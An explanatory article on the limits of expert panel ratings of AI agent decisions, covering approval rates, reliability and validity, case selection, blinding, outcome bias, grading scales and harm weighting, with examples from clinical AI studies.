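# What expert panel ratings of AI agent decisions can and cannot establish

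## What an expert panel rating is and what it is used to claim

An expert panel rating is a grade that a specialist gives to an AI agent's decision. An agent here is a system that chooses and takes actions in a task, or recommends actions for a person to approve. Developers and regulators collect these grades when they have no list of correct decisions to mark the agent against. They usually report the result as a single number, such as "experts approved 92% of the agent's decisions". People then cite that number to support quite different claims about the agent, and it supports some of them much better than others.

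A panel study starts with a set of cases, such as patient records, loan files or recorded stretches of simulated traffic. The agent decides each case and often states its reasons, which may or may not describe how it reached the decision. A panel of domain experts then grades the decisions, the stated reasons or both. Most panels use a coarse scale, such as approve or reject, or four grades from harmful to optimal. Ideally, the experts grade independently. The procedure in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) has several experts grade the same AI responses without seeing one another's judgments, to learn whether separate people who apply the same standards arrive at the same grade. Finally, the organisers decide which grades count as acceptable and calculate the approval rate, which is the share of ratings that meet that standard.

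Many published examples come from medicine. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, respiratory physicians graded the reasoning behind a random sample of 50 of a model's recommendations for pneumonia patients on four dimensions. On the relevance of the evidence, 44 got the top score and six got a partial one. The physicians also classified 45 of the model's errors by how serious they were, rating 43 as safe but suboptimal and two as potentially unsafe. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams*, four oncologists scored AI treatment recommendations for 91 patients with newly diagnosed breast cancer. Panels tend to be small. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded a language model's answers.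 They counted 47 that used five raters or fewer, including 22 that used only one or two.

### An invented panel

The panel below is invented. Five experts each grade the same 200 decisions by an agent on a four-grade scale, producing 1,000 ratings.

| Grade | Ratings per 100 | Ratings in all |
|---|---|---|
| 4, optimal | 20 | 200 |
| 3, acceptable | 72 | 720 |
| 2, inadequate | 8 | 80 |
| 1, harmful | 0 | 0 |

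Grades 3 and 4 count as approval, so the approval rate is 92%.

The 92% figure is a share of the 1,000 ratings that five experts gave to 200 decisions, but it is easy to misread as a share of the decisions. The 80 "inadequate" ratings could all fall on 16 decisions that every expert rejected, or on 80 different decisions that one expert rejected and the other four accepted. In the second case, a majority of the panel backed all 200 decisions. Published figures can also leave their unit unclear. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* reports that an oncology agent reached "correct clinical conclusions" in 91.0% of cases, based on an evaluation of 20 cases. But 91% of 20 is 18.2, so the percentage must be an average over something other than whole cases judged once each.

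Most of the approving ratings in the invented panel were also "acceptable". If the organisers had set the threshold for approval one grade higher, the same 1,000 ratings would have produced a headline approval rate of 20%.

### Why ask a panel at all

People use expert panels because many decisions have no answer key. Where a good key exists, a panel is a poor substitute because it is slower and more expensive, and the experts can make mistakes.

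In some fields, nobody has defined a good decision in a form that a computer could score. Yang and colleagues point out that medical benchmarks, which compare a model's answers with a stored list, miss much of whether an answer suits the patient and the setting. Air traffic control has the same problem, so in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had the instructors who grade human trainees grade the agents.

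In other cases, something like an answer key will exist eventually, but too late to be of use. It may take years to learn whether a treatment plan for breast cancer was a good one, while an expert can give an opinion on it the same day. By the time the outcome is known, the developer will have replaced the model several times. The record will also cover only the treatment the patient received, so it won't directly show how she would have fared on the alternative.

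Some decisions have more than one defensible answer. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for six patient scenarios before they saw any AI recommendation. They chose widely different doses even though they had the same information. Grading against one physician's dose would have marked many competent physicians wrong.

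*Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), from the US military's research agency DARPA, addresses this problem in battlefield triage by borrowing a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so evaluators collect outlines from many experts and check whether the algorithm's outline falls within their spread. A panel with a grade called "acceptable" does something similar with less effort, because each expert can approve a decision that he or she would not have made. But "acceptable" may mean "I would have done this" or only "I can't show that it is wrong", and the approval rate counts both without distinguishing them.

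### Reliability and validity

A set of ratings is useful to the extent that it is reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistent the ratings would be with other raters or on another day. Validity is how well they measure what the study set out to measure, such as whether the decision was right.

Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Suppose that five pharmacists from one hospital grade an agent's doses for elderly patients, and that all five learned the doses from the same table, which sets the dose of one common drug too high. They agree on every case and give the same grades a month later, and a sixth pharmacist from the same hospital would grade as they do. Their ratings are reliable, but the panel approves the agent's decision whenever it prescribes the table's excessive dose of that drug. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the general point in *Validity, Reliability,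 and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that several indicators may agree because they share an institution's bias, so their agreement is evidence of validity only if someone can explain why they measure the intended property.

Expert panels also often have low agreement. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that when 16 experts scored the same material on a five-point scale, the average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.158, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When agreement is that low, a single expert's score depends heavily on which expert gave it, so it can't be a close guide to anything else. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient. This matters in practice because agreement is easy to calculate from the ratings alone, whereas testing validity nearly always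 requires information from outside the panel.

(The medical literature sometimes uses "reliability" for something else. In the review by Yang and colleagues it refers to whether clinicians and patients can depend on the model, which is closer to trustworthiness.)

Validity also depends on the claim the evidence is used to support, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning*. They give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is decent evidence that it can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Evaluators need more evidence the further their claim goes beyond what they measured.

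### Four claims from one number

Suppose that the developer of the agent in the invented panel announces the 92%. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. What was tested is easy to state: five people graded 200 decisions. The claim could be any of these:

1. Experts find the agent's decisions acceptable.
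2. The decisions are right.
3. The decisions lead to good outcomes.
4. People can trust the agent to act.

Each needs more evidence than the one before it.

The panel showed that the five experts approved most of the 200 decisions. The claim that experts find the agent's decisions acceptable is slightly broader. To support it, the developer has to show that other qualified people would have graded the decisions much the same way, and that the 200 cases resemble the ones the agent will meet.

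Claiming that the decisions are right requires a standard other than the panel's approval, and panels sometimes disagree with such standards. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed an AI system's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. They agreed with only 65% of the recommendations, although 95% were consistent with the published guidelines. Either the guidelines left out something that mattered for those patients or the physicians were sometimes mistaken, and the two percentages don't show which.

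A panel's rating also depends on what the experts are asked. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, evaluators found that 99% of nearly 1,500 AI responses matched local guidelines, but they considered advice in 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Only a dozen or so responses departed from the guidelines, so roughly a hundred must have followed them and still contained potentially harmful advice. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, physicians generally thought the system's recommendations clinically appropriate, but the system did not meet the study's preset limits for undertriage, which means sending people to a lower level of care than they need.

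Agreement is even weaker evidence when the experts have seen the agent's answer before giving their own. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 online consultations in which the clinician's diagnosis appeared on the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians had access to the list, so the review describes the figure as concordance rather than accuracy.

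When there is no answer key, what makes a decision "right" depends on the case. Sometimes a correct answer exists but is late or expensive to get, like a diagnosis that a biopsy will settle. Where several decisions are defensible, a right decision is any one of them. In some of the triage dilemmas that interest DARPA, there may be no fact of the matter beyond what experienced people would endorse on reflection. If so, "acceptable" and "right" mean nearly the same thing, but five busy people can still approve a decision that they would reject after another hour's thought or after learning something that the case file left out.

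Expert approval of a decision does not establish that its outcome will be good, because luck can make a right decision turn out badly or a poor one turn out well. The outcome also depends on what people do with the advice. In the African study, the clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the remaining 48. Mukundan and colleagues similarly note that a predictive system's accuracy does not show that using its forecasts to make decisions would improve outcomes. Nor does an agent's high approval rate show that using the agent improves outcomes. To establish that, more ratings are not enough, and the developer needs to follow real cases to their end and compare them with similar cases handled without the agent.

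Saying that the agent can be trusted to act is a claim about how it will behave, often when nobody checks each decision first. Regulators do draw this inference from agreement rates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, for instance, allows looser review of an AI prescription service only if physicians agree with more than 98% of its early decisions. DARPA planned to ask experts more directly, by showing triage professionals unlabeled decisions from two algorithms and a human and asking which of the three they would delegate to. The answers would measure the experts' trust, but whether the agent deserves it depends on how often it fails, how badly, and whether anyone would notice in time. Good outcomes under supervision do not answer this either, because the supervisors may be responsible for some of them. In the African study, the 48 pieces of harmful advice that clinicians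 did not follow did no damage, but an agent with permission to act would have carried them out.

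## Choosing the cases, the experts and what they are shown

Much of what a panel's approval rate can show depends on choices its organisers make before grading begins. They choose the cases and the experts, and decide whether the experts also grade human decisions and what information they see.

### The cases

Suppose that one in ten cases the invented panel's agent will handle is difficult, and that the experts approve 95% of its decisions on routine cases and 65% on difficult ones. A random sample of 200 cases would include about 20 difficult ones, and the approval rate would be about 92%. With the same agent and the same experts, the rate would be 80% if half the sample were difficult and 95% if none of it were.

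A random sample therefore suits a claim about the agent's everyday work, but it is a poor way to learn about rare situations. A situation that arises once in 500 cases has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from a random sample of 200. If a mistake would do most harm in those rare situations, the organisers can include more of them and report their approval rate separately. They can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each rate by how common that kind of case is in practice (here 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92% again).

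Hand-picked cases can show whether the agent can handle a certain kind of problem. A percentage calculated from them describes only those cases. A developer who picked them after seeing the agent's answers could have produced almost any percentage.

Even a random sample represents only the list it was drawn from, and that list may leave out many cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses, at a primary care clinic in Boston. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and the researchers analysed 98. They excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, and staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer, and those who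 took part were younger than the clinic's usual patients. These were sensible precautions in a first trial with real patients, but they mean the study doesn't show how AMIE would handle someone who should go straight to hospital.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how well physicians could supervise a version of AMIE, so they used 60 constructed cases of harder-than-average conditions. Harder cases give the supervisors mistakes to catch, but the scores do not predict how often the system would be right in an ordinary clinic.

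### The experts

Raters need expertise in the question they are answering, which is narrower than expertise in the field. In 51 of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Some studies also asked clinicians whether patients would understand an answer or find it empathetic, which patients can judge better.

In the AMIE clinic study, patients and physician evaluators both rated AMIE's conversations on four points, such as empathy and how well it addressed the patient's concerns. The physicians gave consistently higher ratings on all four. This may only reflect a general difference between physicians and patients, whose views of the same consultation tend to correlate weakly. But the evaluators also had ties to the study. The paper identifies the eight of them by initials that match those of listed authors, and Google's parent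 company, Alphabet, funded the work. The evaluators also knew they were reading an AI's conversations and had no human conversations for comparison.

It is hard to say how much such ties matter, but there is some evidence from Taiwan's national health insurer, which uses expert reviewers to decide which claims to pay. The reviewers worked anonymously in 2016 and had to sign their decisions in 2017. *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions* reports an assessment of 695 cases. After the change, the share of decisions that were too lenient rose from 4% to 13%, the share that were too harsh fell from 11% to 3%, and the total share of inappropriate decisions stayed at about 15%. Something else may have changed between the two years, but the reviewers seem to have become more lenient without becoming more accurate. Panel members whom the developer employs, or might not invite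 back, have a similar reason to be lenient. A developer that has to use its own staff or contacts can at least arrange not to learn who gave which grade.

A published study should also say how the organisers found their experts and how many declined. People who volunteer to grade an AI system may view such systems more or less favourably than their colleagues do.

### Grading human decisions in the same way

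An approval rate of 92% means little until we know how often the same experts would approve human decisions on the same cases. If they would approve 99% of them, the agent's decisions are rejected eight times as often as a human specialist's. If they would approve 85%, the agent is doing better than the people it might replace. Having the same experts grade both also accounts for some experts being stricter than others, because a strict expert is strict with both.

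The AMIE clinic study shows how much a comparison can change how we interpret a number. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment, while a physician watched by screen share, ready to step in. No physician had to stop a conversation. The patient then saw a primary care clinician, usually a physician and sometimes a nurse practitioner. AMIE also wrote a management plan listing proposed tests, treatments and follow-up, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Afterwards, three evaluators per case rated AMIE's and the clinician's management plans and lists of possible diagnoses on five-point scales, without being told which were AMIE's. The researchers took the median of the three grades.

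| What the evaluators graded | AMIE: cases in the top two grades, of 98 | Clinicians: cases in the top two grades, of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 81 | 90 |
| Plan: appropriateness | 81 | 92 |
| Plan: safety | 91 | 93 |
| Plan: practicality | 92 | 98 |
| Plan: cost effectiveness | 83 | 95 |

Physicians gave 94% of AMIE's plans a top-two grade for practicality, compared with all of the clinicians' plans. Reporting AMIE's score alone would hide that difference. The differences in practicality (p = 0.003) and cost effectiveness (p = 0.004) were statistically significant, and the other three were not. That doesn't show that AMIE equalled the clinicians on those three, because the clinicians had the higher count each time and a study of 98 cases can easily miss a moderate difference. However, when the evaluators compared the two plans side by side, they preferred the clinician's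 in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and thought them equal in 47.

The comparison was also uneven. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record. They also received AMIE's transcript and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to review this material, the clinician answered that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. So the human plans partly reflect AMIE's work, and the study can't show how the clinicians would have done without it. To make a clean comparison, a panel should collect the human decisions before the humans see the agent's.

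The study also compared AMIE's lists with a final diagnosis, which three physicians drew from the patient's record eight weeks later. The list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses rested only on the judgment of the clinician who had received AMIE's list. The researchers switched AMIE to a faster underlying model halfway through the study, so all these figures combine results from two versions of the system.

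### Hiding who made the decision

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing whether a decision came from the agent or a person. It matters because a label alone can change a rating. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several experiments on this. In one, 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings when the label said "AI-generated". In another, readers preferred news articles described as human-written, even where the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility in a blind test. However, *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment with short stories, found no reliable difference between the ratings of stories labelled as AI-written (4.52 on average) and those labelled as human-written (4.72).

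In most of this research, members of the public judged art and writing, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be when experts grade decisions. The closest evidence may be *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which suggests that an AI label makes readers more vigilant and an expert label makes them more deferential. If experts react the same way, an unblinded panel would judge an agent's mistake more harshly than a colleague's.

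Removing the label is often not enough to hide whether a person or an AI wrote the advice. In the financial advice study, participants could tell expert advice from AI advice by the way it was written. Brodeur and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite every plan, both AMIE's and the clinicians', to sound as if the chatbot had written it. Each rewritten plan had two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, each 10 to 20 words long. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses than the clinicians, so the researchers also cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one.

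Rewriting outputs before experts rate them can change their clinical content. In a check of 30 of AMIE's rewritten outputs, reviewers found one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes, but they found none in 30 of the clinicians' outputs. The evaluators were also grading a tidied version that nobody would receive in practice. A six-line template may hide the fact that an agent's real plans are rambling or call for too many tests.

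To find out whether the blinding had worked, Brodeur and colleagues asked the evaluators to guess the source. They report that evaluators made a guess and got it right in 59% of cases, which looks close to the 50% that one would expect from tossing a coin. But this figure counts every case without a guess as a failure. The evaluators made a guess in 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right (59 out of 84). Someone who tossed a coin in those same cases would have scored 42%. The blinding made the source harder to tell, but the evaluators could still often tell it. (The figures give one result per case, although three evaluators graded each. If the researchers combined the three guesses, individual evaluators were probably right somewhat less often than 70%.)

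A correlation between evaluators' guesses about the source and their grades is hard to interpret, and doesn't establish that knowing the source biased the grades. An evaluator who finds a plan impractical may correctly conclude that an AI wrote it, because AMIE's plans were less practical. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, warns that when people both rate a work and guess its source, the two answers will be linked whichever question comes first.

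The test would be more informative if organisers offered a "don't know" option, reported accuracy among the guesses, and asked what gave the source away. They can also look only at pairs that the raters thought equally good. If raters still guess correctly there, the clue is probably in the style. To measure bias directly, organisers have to vary the label on both human and agent decisions, for example by telling a random half of the raters the true source of each decision. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that an experiment that varies the label but uses items from only one source can measure the effect of the label but not the effect of the source.

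### Hiding how the case ended

Many panels use past cases, so the organisers know what happened to the patient or the loan. The experts should not know the outcome when they grade the decision, because it can change their ratings. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where something had gone wrong. Each case had a second version that was identical except for the severity of the injury. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

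One could defend the anesthesiologists, because a bad result is often a sign that somebody overlooked something, and a reviewer who doesn't know everything the doctor knew can reasonably take it as a clue. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, accept this point, so they gave people all the relevant information that the decision maker had, including the probabilities, to ensure that the outcome added no information. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), 20 students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, an effect that Baron and Hershey call outcome bias.

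Telling raters to ignore the outcome probably won't stop it from affecting their ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass experiment with 692 people and found that the outcome had a large effect on ratings. The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

Knowing the outcome can sway experts' ratings too, and their comments may not reveal it. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 physicians who supervise trainees scored a trainee's diagnostic reasoning from 1 to 10. The reasoning was the same in both versions of each case, but the average score was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark was 6, so the average was a pass after a good outcome and a fail after a bad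 one. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process rather than the result, so someone reading them would have seen criticism of the reasoning but little sign that the outcome had influenced it.

Outcome bias may be weaker for very good decisions. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* tested 191 clinicians, mostly emergency physicians, on four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three cases but made no difference in the fourth, which the researchers wrote to show excellent care. This is only one case, but if the pattern holds more widely, outcome bias most distorts ratings of decisions that are defensible but not ideal. Most ratings in the invented panel were of such decisions.

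The simplest precaution is to cut the record off at the moment of the decision. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, similarly advises against revealing the outcome to people who are classifying diagnostic mistakes. Hiding the outcome takes some care, because a later note or the fact that the case came from a complaints file can reveal it. For some questions, raters need to know the correct answer. In the AMIE clinic study, the top grade for a list of diagnoses went to a sensible list that included the correct one, and a rater can't apply that standard without a view on which diagnosis was correct. Organisers can ask raters to grade the plan before revealing the diagnosis.

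### Showing facts that the agent left out

An agent's own summary of a case is usually shorter than the file, which saves busy raters time. But an expert who reads only the summary cannot tell if the agent has left out a fact, and the decision may look sound because the fact that counts against it is missing.

Vedadi and colleagues found an example in AMIE's note on one patient, which left out pain in the upper right abdomen and then explained that cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, was less likely. Pain there is a typical sign of cholecystitis, so a physician with only the note would have read a reasonable argument from incomplete facts. Human notes had the same weakness. The researchers found invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5% for AMIE, and 21% and 14.3% for the two groups of clinicians they compared it with.

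The physicians who oversaw AMIE in that study could check the note against the full transcript of the interview. This exposes anything the patient mentioned and AMIE then dropped, but it can't expose what AMIE never asked about. For that, the raters need a source of facts that does not depend on the agent, such as the original record. (Organisers may have good reason to withhold the agent's stated reasons from some raters, but not the facts of the case.)

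Vedadi and colleagues could go further because they had constructed their 60 cases, each with a correct diagnosis, a list of recommended next steps and ten "red flag" symptoms to ask about. Actors played each patient three times by text chat: once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The interviewers had to avoid giving medical advice. They then wrote a note and a draft message to the patient. A more experienced physician, who did not know who had conducted the interview, could edit and approve these. Other physicians, who could see the prepared answers, graded the results.

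The answer key made it possible to count omissions. AMIE asked about 64% of the red flags, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40% and 52%. A language model checked the notes against the key and marked AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE's plans covered only 39% of the recommended next steps, and the clinicians' plans covered 33% and 34%.

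When all three groups miss most of the steps a key recommends, the key may list more than a sensible clinician would do. Vedadi and colleagues say that even a very good clinician would not be expected to ask about every red flag. They also warn that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in interviewing patients by text without giving advice. The gap between AMIE and the clinicians is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests.

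The prepared answers are more useful for judging the overseers' approval. The overseers accepted AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93% of cases, which is close to the approval rate in the invented panel, but the physicians who had the prepared answers thought the overseer had made the right decision in only 50%. In another 43% they thought the overseer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 7% they thought there had not been enough information to send it. Some of these objections may reflect ordinary disagreement between physicians, or confusion about what the edits were for, since the overseers had little training in the task.

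## Building the scale and the grading rules

The form on which experts record their judgments limits what anyone can learn from them. If it offers only "approve" and "reject", nobody can later tell from the ratings which rejected decisions were merely clumsy and which were dangerous.

### How many grades

A coarse scale saves the experts time and makes agreement easier. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to patients' questions on a five-step scale from "disagree" to "agree". They merged the five steps into three for analysis, because separating "agree" from "partially agree" had added variability but nothing useful.

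Experts agree more often on a shorter scale partly because it has fewer grades to choose from. Suppose one expert gives a decision a 4 and another gives it a 3 on a four-grade scale. If the scale is reduced to approve or reject and both grades count as approval, the two experts now agree, although neither has changed their mind. Higher agreement on a shorter scale therefore doesn't show that the experts are judging any better.

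A coarse scale also loses information about severity. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, physicians considered 43 of 45 errors safe and two potentially unsafe. A count of right and wrong answers would have treated all 45 alike. A coarse scale also doesn't record how sure experts were, so one who hesitated for five minutes gives the same approval as one who had no doubts. Even a finer scale would not show what caused an error. Both potentially unsafe recommendations failed to take enough account of the patient's liver or kidney function, which a developer can try to fix, but adding more grades would not have revealed this. To learn causes, organisers have to ask for a written comment or offer a list of faults to tick.

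Organisers can merge grades after a study but can't split them, so it makes sense to offer experts a few more grades than the organisers plan to report. An even number of grades forces each expert to choose a side. With an odd number, some will use the middle grade to mean "borderline" and others to mean "I can't tell", so the form should have a separate box for experts who can't judge the case.

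### Wording the grades and choosing the cut

An anchor is a written description of what a grade means. Without anchors, each expert has to guess. An anchor for "acceptable" could be "I might have decided differently, but a competent colleague could defend this on the facts in the file". Bologna and colleagues gave their physicians a codebook with definitions, criteria and real examples to consult throughout.

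Anchoring a scale to specific behaviour does not guarantee good ratings. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review, describes a study of ten nursing homes that used such scales. Independent raters agreed with each other, but their ratings still clustered at the lenient end.

Anchors matter most around the cut, the point on the scale where approval begins. In *Validating an assessment and feedback instrument for use in dietetics education*, supervisors rated scripted consultations for which a panel had already set reference scores. Their ratings matched those scores best when the performance was unsatisfactory or superior, and less well in between. In the invented panel, 80 of every 100 ratings are "acceptable" or "inadequate", the grades on either side of the cut. If its experts resemble those supervisors, the approval rate depends on the distinction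 they find hardest to make. Organisers can help by including examples of decisions just above and just below the cut.

The approval rate can depend heavily on which grades count as approval. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports how experts in Kenya graded a system's advice on newborn care in 118 scenarios. They rated 88 recommendations correct, 18 partially correct and 12 incorrect. The approval rate is 75% if "partially correct" counts as a failure and 90% if it counts as a success. Either choice could be reasonable, depending on which part of the advice was wrong, but organisers should write down their choice before seeing the ratings so that they can't pick the more flattering figure.

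### Two agents with the same approval rate

Suppose that the invented panel also grades a second agent on the same 200 cases.

| Per 100 ratings | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4, optimal | 20 | 60 |
| 3, acceptable | 72 | 32 |
| 2, inadequate | 8 | 2 |
| 1, harmful | 0 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 92% | 92% |
| Mean grade | 3.12 | 3.46 |

The approval rates are identical, but the second agent has both the higher mean and all the harmful ratings. The median doesn't help, because it also favors the second agent, 4 to 3. Moving the approval cutoff only changes which agent looks better. If approval required an "optimal" grade, the second agent would lead 60% to 20%. If it required any grade other than "harmful", the first would lead 100% to 94%.

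The mean is a problem because the grades have an order but no fixed distances between them. Per 100 ratings, going from the first agent to the second raises 40 from acceptable to optimal and lowers six from inadequate to harmful. The mean counts each of these steps as one point, so the second agent scores 0.34 higher. But the first agent is better if the step from inadequate to harmful matters more than about 6.7 times as much (40 ÷ 6) as the step from acceptable to optimal. Most people would probably say it does for drug doses, but it may not for restaurant recommendations. The ratings don't show how much more the harmful step matters, so organisers who publish a mean have made that judgment themselves, perhaps without noticing.

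It is safer to publish the number of ratings in every grade and to set a separate limit on decisions rated harmful. Reporting only the top grade has the same weakness as reporting the mean. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a study of 461 virtual visits in which reviewers rated 77.1% of an AI system's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the treating physicians' decisions. This result favours the system, but the second agent above scores three times as high as the first on the same measure.

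### A scale for harm

The four-grade scale also uses its top three grades for a decision's quality and its bottom grade for the consequences, so an expert cannot record that a decision was slightly wrong but very dangerous, or badly wrong but harmless.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate scale for a medical safety benchmark. They based 100 cases on real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. For each case they listed many actions a physician might take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. The scale combines the RAND/UCLA method, which weighs an action's expected benefits against its expected harms, with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity.

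| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The agent should recommend this | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None assigned |
| 3, 2, 1 | The agent should not recommend this | Mild, moderate or severe harm from doing it |

The physicians rated possible actions rather than any agent's answers, so the researchers could reuse the ratings for dozens of models. A language model matched each system's advice to the rated actions.

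The scale records harm from omission, which an ordinary panel can easily miss because experts who see only the agent's recommendations will notice a bad one more readily than an absent one. Yet omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, while doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37%. However, the automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians might not think a consultation has to cover. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a sensible physician would be misled, but a panel's form should still include a question about what the agent left out.

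Wu and colleagues count an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lower it by one level. This keeps one physician from determining the result, but it also discounts a physician who has spotted something the others missed. The organisers of the invented panel must also decide whether to require unanimity. The second agent's 60 harmful ratings (out of 1,000) could come from 12 decisions that all five experts considered harmful, or from 60 decisions that only one expert considered harmful. If unanimity were required, the agent would have 12 harmful decisions in the first case and none in the second.

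The physicians' ratings were "concordant" for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, meaning that all three fell within a three-point range. This is good evidence that they agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on severity, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though they describe mild, moderate and severe harm. However, 84% of the ratings were identical or had only one physician a single point away from the other two. The physicians also rated only medical harm to the patient, so a wasteful test could receive a mild rating or none.

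To combine the errors into one score, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. If "inadequate" in the invented panel counted as a moderate harm and "harmful" as a severe one, the first agent would have 64 points of harm per 100 ratings and the second would have 160, which reverses their order by mean rating. But nobody measured whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The researchers chose weights for which small changes would hardly affect the ranking of the models. That makes the ranking more dependable, but a hospital can't learn from it how many mild harms to accept to avoid a severe one.

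### The halo effect and separate grades

A panel should grade the decision, the stated reasons and the potential harm separately. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, physicians agreed with 65% of an AI system's recommendations on breathing support. They also checked its explanations and found wrong content or a clinically important omission in 11 of the 20 cases. If the 65% refers to the same 20 cases, the physicians disagreed with only seven recommendations, so they agreed with at least four that had faulty explanations. A single grade for each of those four would have hidden either the sound advice or the faulty explanation.

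The physicians also graded the likelihood of harm separately from its extent. A single "harmful" grade can't distinguish likely minor harm from unlikely fatal harm. The physicians thought harm was highly likely in only one of the 11 cases, but in two cases they thought any harm that did occur could have been severe or fatal.

Adding more columns to the form may not produce more information, because of the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression colours the grades for particular qualities. *Challenges in measuring ACGME competencies* found that when evaluators graded trainee physicians in emergency medicine and neurology on six competencies, any one of the grades could essentially replace the others. In *Variability and dimensionality of students’ and supervisors’ mini-CEX scores*, six grades for medical students also reduced to a single factor, even though some of the qualities,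 such as counselling and organisation, seem to have little in common. When grades are this uniform, the evaluators have probably recorded one impression six times, although students who are good at one thing may also be good at others. A developer who reports six high scores from such a form therefore gives readers little more information than one score would.

Overall impressions can also come from qualities nobody asked about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 AI responses. The ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with the researchers' text measures of the qualities the survey had covered, such as factuality. The raters were members of the public giving overall scores. Experts with a checklist may do better, but good formatting would probably still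 influence them.

Organisers can reduce the halo effect by asking questions with more factual answers. "Did the agent overlook anything in the file that would change the decision?" leaves less room for a general impression than "How thorough was the agent?" Organisers can also ask for evidence with each grade, or have some experts grade the decisions and others the reasons. The nursing review cites a finding that the order of the criteria influences the halo effect, which is a reason to vary the order between raters.
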